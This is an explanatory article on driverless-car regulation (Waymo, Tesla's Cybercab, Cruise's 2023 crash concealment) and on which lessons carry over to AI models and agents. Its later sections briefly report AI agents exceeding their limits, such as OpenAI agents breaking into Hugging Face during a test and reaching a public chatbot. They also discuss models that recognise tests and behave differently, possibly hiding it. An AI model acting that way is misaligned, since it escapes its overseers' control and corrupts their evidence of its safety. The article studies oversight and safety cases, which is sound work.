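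Such a crash would probably be minor, while a car that passes a stopped school bus could kill a child. Having time to check the correction would have been worth the modest harm of a suspension, but the suspension would have stopped every ride in the city to prevent something that happens only near school buses. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as using the apps that track school buses to route cars around them, or putting safety drivers in the cars. Routing seems better because people are poor at watching for rare errors, but it works only where the tracking data are reliable.

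Restrictions on freeways are simpler because the company knows where the freeways are and can usually send its cars another way. A complete ban also keeps cars out of freeway construction zones that nobody has marked on a map. Riders have longer trips as a result, but Waymo accepted that in April and May before any regulator ordered it to.

Restrictions are harder to design around changing conditions. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while Waymo developed a permanent one. But in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were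 entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. Forecasts can miss floods, so the car still needs to be able to stop when it detects deep water.

A company also has to decide when to lift a restriction. Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the construction-zone update. Outsiders could have judged whether nine days were enough if Waymo had first set how many construction zones the cars had to handle correctly with safety drivers on board, and then published the results. California now requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV has not publicly stated a required number either.

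### A low injury rate and an imminent hazard

Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes is consistent with California's order because that figure leaves out freeways. Even if it included them, a serious danger in the few miles that pass through construction zones could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

The absence of injuries in those zones is also weak evidence of safety. The filings and press reports describe 16 incursions between April and November and mention no injuries. If each had carried a 1% chance of killing a worker, there would still have been an 85% chance of no deaths. From 16 incursions without injury, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of harm in each is below about 17%. Even that limit assumes the incursions were independent, and those into the same closure were not.

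Speed makes the possible harm worse. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, and people working in a closed lane don't expect traffic in it. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, notes in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delays in reaching remote staff also matter more on freeways.

The order also keeps most of the benefit of Waymo's cars. They may still drive on surface streets, where, by the company's figures, they prevent about 12 injury crashes a week. If California had suspended the whole service over the construction zones, it would also have stopped the driving on surface streets, which has the best evidence of safety, while construction zones have the least.

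The restriction could still cause some harm if riders switch to human drivers on the freeway, or if Waymo's cars take longer routes on surface streets, where crashes are more common. Nobody can estimate this harm without a crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, and the company had offered freeway rides for only a year, with interruptions. But construction workers would bear the risk of lifting the restriction too early, and two sets of corrections had already failed.

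## Who checks the developers' claims, and how is public trust won or lost?

Twice in a year, Waymo announced that it had fixed a fault in its cars, and later incidents showed that the problem remained. A driverless car's developer holds the software, recordings and mileage data, so it knows far more about the car than anyone who has to check it. Governments differ in how much proof they ask for before the car carries passengers and how much they leave until something goes wrong.

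### Proof before launch or after it

| Regime | What the developer must show | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The vehicle's equipment meets federal standards | The developer, before sale; NHTSA can check later |
| California | Test miles and a safety case | The state's DMV, at each permit stage |
| European Union | The vehicle type meets EU requirements | A national authority, before sale |
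| UN regulation, adopted but not yet in force | A safety management system, tests and a safety case | A national authority, before sale |
| UK Act of 2024, not yet fully in force | The car can drive itself safely and legally | The government, before the car may drive itself |

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. NHTSA can examine the certificate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a defect. This system lets companies launch quickly, but no federal standard tests how well a computer drives. EVwire reports that NHTSA is developing requirements for that.

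Congress has not filled the gap. The House of Representatives passed a driverless-car bill in 2017, but the Senate did not. A draft House bill from early 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case and let them sell many more vehicles that don't meet the equipment standards. In autumn 2026, NHTSA was still applying a vehicle safety law from 1966.

California also requires permits. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules the agency adopted on 28 April. Before deploying cars commercially, a developer must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change,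 according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The 50,000 miles required for the permit are weak evidence of safety. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car that had five times as many would still have a 39% chance of completing the miles without an injury crash. The permit's value as evidence of safety therefore depends on how well the DMV examines the safety case.

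The DMV also has new ways to respond when a driverless car drives badly. Until April it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now limit a fleet's size, operating hours, roads or weather conditions, so it can impose a measure like November's freeway ban without stopping the whole service.

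Police can send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice has no set penalty, and the manufacturer has to forward it to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so a company that failed to forward one might not get caught. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what the notices lead to.

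In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. EU rules let a manufacturer register at most 1,500 driverless cars of one model a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026).

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They require developers to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to write a safety case, and to monitor the cars in service (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single performance threshold, so authorities will have to use their judgment.

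The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the first treaty will accept each other's approvals, and a UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second. Canada still has to write its own rules (Vorano, 2026, *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*), and the vote did not replace self-certification in the United States.

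Approval before sale is in theory the stronger check, but its effectiveness depends on what the authority tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that had passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions only during it. Researchers in West Virginia helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. An authority that approves driverless cars likewise needs evidence from ordinary driving, both before and after approval.

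Britain's Automated Vehicles Act would make a named company answerable for how each authorised car drives, and let government inspectors investigate incidents. It also makes it a crime for that company to withhold or falsify safety information, and a more serious crime if someone dies or is badly hurt. The government plans to have the full system running in 2027.

### How Tesla certified a car with no brake pedal

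On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an examination covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards did not apply to the car.

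A week later, NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) demanded sworn answers to 21 requests. Tesla has to explain how it decided that the car complied with each standard. The most awkward request concerns brakes, because the braking standard requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA had already said publicly that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without one, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

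NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with a temporary steering wheel and pedals attached. If so, removing them might break a separate law against disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla has a reasonable engineering argument. A brake pedal does nothing for safety if nobody is there to press it, and in June NHTSA itself proposed dropping the requirement for such cars, provided they can still stop within the required distance. But the rule remains law until NHTSA changes it, and Tesla could have applied for an exemption. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, an exemption lets a company sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year if it shows that they are at least as safe overall as compliant ones.

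Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, took that route, applying in August 2025 and receiving its exemption the following July. It also had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles fully met the standards, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). Tesla avoided both the wait and the limit by declaring that its car already complied. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that the limit would conflict with Elon Musk's plan to build millions of Cybercabs.

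Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told International Business Times that the Cybercab could not comply with the standards under any reasonable interpretation (*NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*). Koopman expected that regulators could take years to settle the matter while the cars kept driving. By 10 November, Tesla had registered 573 Cybercabs in Texas (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026).

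NHTSA has not found that Tesla's Cybercab breaks any federal safety standard, but outsiders cannot assess Tesla's reasons for saying it complies. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond to NHTSA, which gave it until 30 October. Tesla then marked its entire response as confidential business information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Only a 30-page guide for emergency workers is public. NHTSA's chief counsel can still require a public version of the response (UA.News, *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*).

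Even full public answers to NHTSA's questions would reveal little about how well the Cybercab drives, because the questions concern equipment. A car could meet every equipment standard and still fail to brake for a child. The exemption process at least requires a company to argue that its vehicle is as safe overall as a conventional one. Tesla did its own certification instead, so it did not have to make that argument to anyone before launch.

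### What crash reports leave out

Once cars are on the road, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, covers crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

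According to the California State Assembly, companies operating automated vehicles reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before its June hearing. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals don't show how dangerous the cars are, because companies don't have to report how far they drove. They must also report crashes that someone else caused, such as when a driverless car is hit from behind at a red light, and the totals count these the same as crashes the driverless car caused.

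Crash reports leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine. California's new rules cover some of this by requiring companies to report every case in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The DMV had previously learned about such cases from social media and the news. Companies must also report their mileage, including after commercial launch.

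That definition is narrow, though. Nearly all the long stops by Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut ended when the car drove on by itself, so the new rule would have covered only a small fraction of them. Companies have to report hard braking only while they are testing, when they have the fewest cars on the road.

Under the federal order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. Without these, outsiders can learn that a crash happened but often can't tell why.

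Soha, citing NHTSA data from 16 November, counts eight crashes in the Cybercab's first crash reports. Four involved driverless cars in Austin at less than 5 mph, with no injuries. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of which hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four supervised crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the driver or somebody else made the mistake.

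### Waymo's disclosure, Tesla's, and who pays the auditors

Developers have some commercial reason to keep detailed crash descriptions secret, because they could reveal something about how the software works. But Waymo competes in the same market and still publishes its descriptions. It also publishes its driverless mileage by area, which let outside researchers calculate that its advantage in San Francisco was smaller than the company's own figure.

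Waymo has not published its safety case, its numerical targets for releasing software or how often its remote staff help, but outsiders can still check its main safety claim. They can't do the same for Tesla's driverless service, because Tesla's best-known crash figures come from cars with a supervising driver. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 2025 questions about the service had no public version either.

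The safety of Tesla's driverless cars is much less certain than that of Waymo's, but this doesn't show that Tesla's are more dangerous. A company with good results has more reason to publish them, though it may still keep them secret. A regulator deciding how fast a fleet may grow should take the uncertainty about its safety into account.

Independent audits could reduce the uncertainty, but those done so far have examined narrow questions. TÜV SÜD checked whether Waymo had a sound process for writing its safety case. Companies normally pay for such audits of their own work. US insurers funded the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes, which makes it more independent, but the researchers had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo helped to write the larger of the insurance-claims studies.

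A more useful audit would compare a random sample of the cars' own logs with the published mileage and crash list. Alvarez (2026) reports in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* that the new UN rules will require developers to have independently audited safety management systems. That will make audits routine, but auditing how a developer manages safety doesn't verify its published mileage and crash figures.

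### Cruise, October 2023

All these checks rely partly on the company telling the truth, and Cruise's fall shows what can happen when a regulator concludes that it hasn't. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency workers and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

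#### The collision and the pull-over

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

Then the car started moving again. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over rather than block traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

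Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software had not kept track of her. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Pulling over is usually the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further injury because the software was not tracking the woman's position.

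In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Its engineers could identify and correct what had gone wrong in this crash.

#### What Cruise told people

When Cruise's staff met NHTSA, the DMV and city officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman. The staff tried to play the full video without mentioning the dragging, leaving officials to notice it themselves, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise also showed reporters footage that ended before the car pulled over, and left the dragging out of its first written crash report to NHTSA.

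The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the rest from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. The company under investigation had paid for the report, which is a reason for caution about that last finding. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, which suggests more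 than poor judgment.

Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in all: $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, and kept some of the technology for its driver-assistance system.

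#### Two failures

Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid from the start, because a car that drives on with a person underneath is a good reason to stop a fleet. But the DMV could then have judged the danger from the evidence, and Cruise could have shown how it had corrected the software. The lack of candour was harder to repair because it gave the regulator reason to doubt everything else the company had reported, including any simulation results.

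Honest reporting also can't substitute for safety. A car that keeps dragging people is dangerous even if the company promptly reports every incident. When a company reports a fault honestly, regulators should be patient about how it corrects the fault, but they shouldn't let it keep exposing people to the danger.

### What surveys show about trust

In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA asked US drivers how they felt about riding in a self-driving car. It found that 13% would trust the car, up from 9% the year before. Another 61% would be afraid, and most of the rest were unsure.

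A 2026 poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, asked about sharing the road with driverless vehicles rather than riding in them. According to the California State Assembly, 81% of Americans were concerned about driverless cars and 85% about driverless trucks. The Assembly's paper gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. People who would accept the cars with a few safeguards might still say they were concerned. In the same poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

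San Francisco's residents have more experience of the cars. The Assembly also cites a survey there by SafeTREC, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, again without giving its sample size or wording. In that survey, 51% of pedestrians and cyclists trusted automated vehicles, as did 47% of other drivers and 72.5% of people who rode in them.

This comparison can't show whether riding builds trust, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride. Suppose 51% of residents trusted the cars and were about two and a half times as likely to ride as everyone else. Then 72.5% of riders would trust the cars even if riding changed nobody's mind. Researchers could measure the effect by questioning people before and after their first ride. Preferably, they would recruit people who had never ridden and offer free rides to a random half of them.

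There is slightly better evidence that bad news reduces trust. AAA found that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, as is usual, chance would rarely produce a difference this large. A fatal Tesla crash in the same month as Herzberg's death also made the news, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of either crash. The share rose and fell over the following years, and by 2025 it was slightly below its level before the two crashes.

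### Deserving trust

These surveys measure whether people trust the cars, not whether the cars and their makers deserve that trust. A driver who stops watching a Level 2 system trusts it too much, while a San Franciscan who refuses to cross in front of a Waymo car probably trusts it too little, given how rarely those cars have injured pedestrians. Cruise's passengers in September 2023 could not have known that their car might drive on with someone underneath it.

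A developer can raise trust with advertising, free rides or smooth braking without changing the risk. To deserve trust, it has to be safe and honest when nobody is checking, and outsiders can only estimate that from the times when somebody does check. They learn the most when the truth is damaging to the company, such as when a crash report describes its own car's mistake or when it misses a target it has published.

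The 61% who would be reassured by minimum government requirements are being sensible, but a weak requirement could reassure them as much as a strong one. If a legislature adopted California's 50,000 test miles without a serious review of the safety case, many people might trust the cars more even though the cars were no safer.

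## Which lessons carry over to other AI systems?

In 2023 Missy Cummings, who had recently been senior safety adviser at NHTSA, compared driverless cars with other AI in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She started from the fact that a driverless car and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, both make statistical guesses based on their training data. She drew five lessons:

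- Automation doesn't remove human error. It moves the error from the driver to the people who write the software, where it can stay hidden for longer.
- AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking for no obvious reason.
- Good guesses are not the same as good judgment. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it expected an oncoming car to turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The two cars collided, injuring passengers in both.
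- AI needs maintenance as the world changes. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus after its software assumed the bus had ordinary dimensions and rejected a correct lidar reading.
- One system's failure can disrupt everything around it. On one occasion, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to remote staff and caused a huge traffic jam.

Cummings concluded that regulators should set operating boundaries for AI systems, issue permits, and hire people who understand the technology.

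Waymo's later record, including the school-bus violations and the San Francisco power cut, supports much of this. But Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, which is not true of Waymo's. Her claim that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough was too strong even in 2023, because researchers at Anthropic had reported a year earlier that large models could often predict whether their answers were right. Even if Waymo's cars lack judgment, they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

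One big difference, according to Cummings, was that a car could kill people while a language model could only produce nonsense. That difference has shrunk now that developers build agents that use language models to run commands, write software and operate websites. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Koopman now applies his work on cars to any machine whose AI can affect the outside world, including medical devices and household robots. He calls it "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (quoted in James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). He wants developers to learn safety engineering, security and human-computer interaction as well as machine learning. The safety methods used for driverless cars may carry over better than the laws. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging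 Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, argue that existing policies for driverless cars and industrial robots don't cover all the risks from such machines.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Later that year, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The writer of the safety case first describes who might attack, what they might target and how the model could help. The writer then chooses test tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, such as breaking into a practice computer. If the model fails them, the writer argues that it lacks the dangerous ability.

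The table compares this with the invented safety case for a car at a pedestrian crossing.

| | Car at a crossing | Model and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The car yields to pedestrians | The model can't give dangerous help |
| Subclaims | The car does each necessary step reliably | The model can't help with each kind of attack |
| Evidence | The car succeeds in tests | The model fails in tests |
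| Possible defeater | Rain affects both sensors | Somebody gets better results with other prompts or tools |

Showing that a model can't do something is harder than showing that a car can. If a model fails a task 100 times, the testers may just have written poor prompts, and an attacker with better tools could succeed months later with the same model.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also find a gap in the template's reasoning. Its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They object more broadly that developers mostly argue from tests done just before release, whereas aircraft engineers argue from decisions made throughout the design, with testing as only one part of the case. A comparable case for an AI model would include, for example, what its developer changed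 in training to limit the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

Developers should record those decisions, but the decisions are weaker evidence than an aircraft engineer's. An engineer can often calculate how a thicker part will behave, while an AI developer usually has to test the model to find out what a change in training did. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason traditional safety cases are not enough for AI. They add that evaluators often have no agreed right answers, so the only option is to compare a system with whatever people already use. They also warn that a company may build its product on another firm's model, which can change without notice.

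Driverless cars already have the first two problems. Engineers train much of the software rather than specifying its behaviour, and positive risk balance compares the cars with existing drivers. The third is largely new because Waymo decides when to update its own cars, whereas a bank that builds a service on someone else's model may have to repeat its tests without knowing what changed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI says it is working towards a full safety case, and acknowledges that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training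 AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone on another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority safety alert in time.

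The dissenting report answers Leveson's worry about biased safety cases better than Waymo's columns for limitations do, because somebody has the job of arguing the other side. But all three people with a veto work for OpenAI. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. That goes further than TÜV SÜD's audit of how Waymo writes its safety case. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential material out of its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi still considers the arrangement weaker than chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

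The blogger thezvi doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Waymo's school-bus violations support this second point, since counting only crashes would have missed them.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they delete a file, send a message or spend money. Like a Level 2 driver, the person can easily stop checking, because nearly every request is harmless. Otherwise the job is closer to remote assistance, because the agent asks before acting and can usually wait for an answer. The person doesn't have to notice a hazard unprompted or react within two seconds.

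The request can still be hard to judge. A driver who looks up can see a stopped lorry, but a person approving 400 lines of code may not be able to tell what the code will do. The agent often writes the description that the person relies on, as the Waymo car did when it sent a query about the school bus in Austin.

People also tend to accept a suggestion because a computer made it, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%. These radiologists saw many wrong suggestions in a short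 time, so people who rarely see one might do even worse.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. This may reflect approval fatigue, where people get so many requests that they stop reading them, but careful review could also produce a high approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9%.

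A company could measure how often its staff catch dangerous requests by mixing in fake ones that do nothing if somebody approves them. If the staff caught 70 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 60% and 79%.

The company could also have the agent ask for approval less often. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a supervisor has 20 minutes to check them, each request gets six seconds. If letting the agent read ordinary files without asking cuts this to 10 requests a day, each gets two minutes. The risk is that some actions that no longer need approval will be dangerous, and nobody will check them.

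When the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

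Article 14 is right to put duties on the designer as well as the supervisor, but making supervisors aware of a system's limits is a weak remedy. The drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track knew the car's limits, and many still crashed. A second reviewer helps little if both reviewers see the same misleading information. The article's word "effectively" is more useful, because an authority could interpret it as requiring a measured catch rate. The article applies only to uses the law lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it doesn't automatically cover a general coding agent.

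#### Who is responsible for a bad approval?

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks who is responsible when a person gives a machine bad advice. He imagines a shuttle that steers itself while a driver on board works the pedals. The company moves the driver to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Later the shuttle makes most decisions itself and prompts the operator only when it can't determine whether a light is green. Finally, the company renames the operator a "remote assistant" and says the software does all the driving.

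The last step doesn't change how the shuttle works. If the operator presses "go" at a red light, the shuttle still goes. Koopman argues that anyone whose advice is likely to change a car's behaviour in a way that affects safety should owe other road users the same duty of care as a driver. Otherwise victims can't sue for the operator's negligence and have to prove that the product was defective, which is harder and more expensive. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator, and a moped rider lost control and fell.

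Koopman expects the same problem with most safety-critical machines that use AI. With software agents, a company might instead blame the person who clicked "approve", which would be unfair to an employee who had six seconds per request. Koopman's approach is better here than it may sound, because an employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence and also decides how many requests each person has to check.

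### Widening access in stages

Waymo expanded its operational design domain from suburban streets to city centres and then freeways. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf's proposal to define such domains for other AI systems, including general-purpose ones. A developer can widen a model's domain by letting more people use the model or giving it more permissions, such as access to the internet or a bank account.

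OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. The company first trains and tests a model in isolated environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it outside the company. Each step requires a safety review.

An AI agent's permissions are in one way easier to enforce than limits on when and where a car may drive. A car that isn't allowed to drive in fog has to detect the fog, but an agent without payment details can't make a payment, whether or not it understands that it shouldn't. Such barriers can still have gaps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot during a training task. Applying safeguards only at release is also too late, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in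 Tempe was being tested too.

The formula for miles without a death also works for agents. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 30,000 refund requests without a wrong payment. The company can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 10,000, so it should expect at most about one wrong payment in the next 10,000 similar requests. If the agent can pay out no more than €50 per request, the expected loss is at most about €50. With a limit of €5,000, the expected loss could be about €5,000 on the same evidence. A company can therefore raise the limit as successful requests accumulate, keeping the possible loss small at each stage.

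Evidence from one stage may be of little use in predicting the hazards of the next. Waymo's miles on city streets didn't show how its cars would behave in freeway construction zones. Similarly, a year of reading files without a mistake is poor evidence that an agent can safely delete them.

Some stages also cannot be reversed. Waymo could take its cars off freeways as soon as a problem appeared, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access to it. But once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy. Publishing weights therefore requires much stronger evidence than a step the company could undo.

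It also matters who decides when to move to the next stage. California's DMV decides for driverless cars, while OpenAI decides for its own models, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of capability thresholds. They did not specify who would enforce this.

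The proposed thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI publishes. Perplexity could therefore mislead regulators much as disengagement counts did, especially if a company can make a model more dangerous without changing its score.

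### Where the analogy breaks down

A driverless car has one task, and miles driven are a reasonable measure of how much of it the car has done. A general-purpose model might write a poem in one conversation and change a hospital's software in the next, so a failure rate per conversation means little. Human drivers also provide a benchmark for driverless cars, as human programmers do for coding agents, but no human job resembles answering questions from millions of strangers, including a few who want to build weapons.

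Driverless cars, like other AI systems, can make mistakes that are easy to miss. Crashes are more noticeable than a security flaw that an AI agent introduces into a program, which may go undetected for months. But Waymo's school-bus violations were discovered largely through cameras on the buses.

Attackers are a bigger problem for other AI systems than for driverless cars, because pedestrians don't usually try to make a car hit them. If a model's safeguards fail on one harmful request in 10,000, an attacker who automates 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the successful request with others. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of safety against deliberate misuse. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) accepts that no set of defences will stop every new attack by a determined adversary.

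A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this because engineers programmed them to, but a model could learn it in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 tests. If it can't tell the tests from real use, its developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in about 3,300 cases. If it recognises 95% of the tests, only the other 500 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to one in 167. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests, but if a model hides that it does, even the corrected limit could be too optimistic.

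The most serious difference is the size of the possible harm. Waymo's engineers have repeatedly corrected faults after an incident, and even a fault shared by the whole fleet would probably cause only a few crashes before the company stopped the cars. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, its developers might have no chance to fix the fault and try again. They also couldn't wait for a statistical record, because showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

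### Which methods still work?

Because of these differences, a long record of ordinary use can't prove that a general-purpose model is safe from misuse or catastrophe. The differences matter less for methods that don't need a crash rate. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. It also could not have waited for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate. Engineers can still map who controls an AI agent, ask what happens if a command is wrong or late, and have someone outside the team challenge the safety argument. Adversaries make this work harder, because the analysis has to account for people who will look for whatever it left out.

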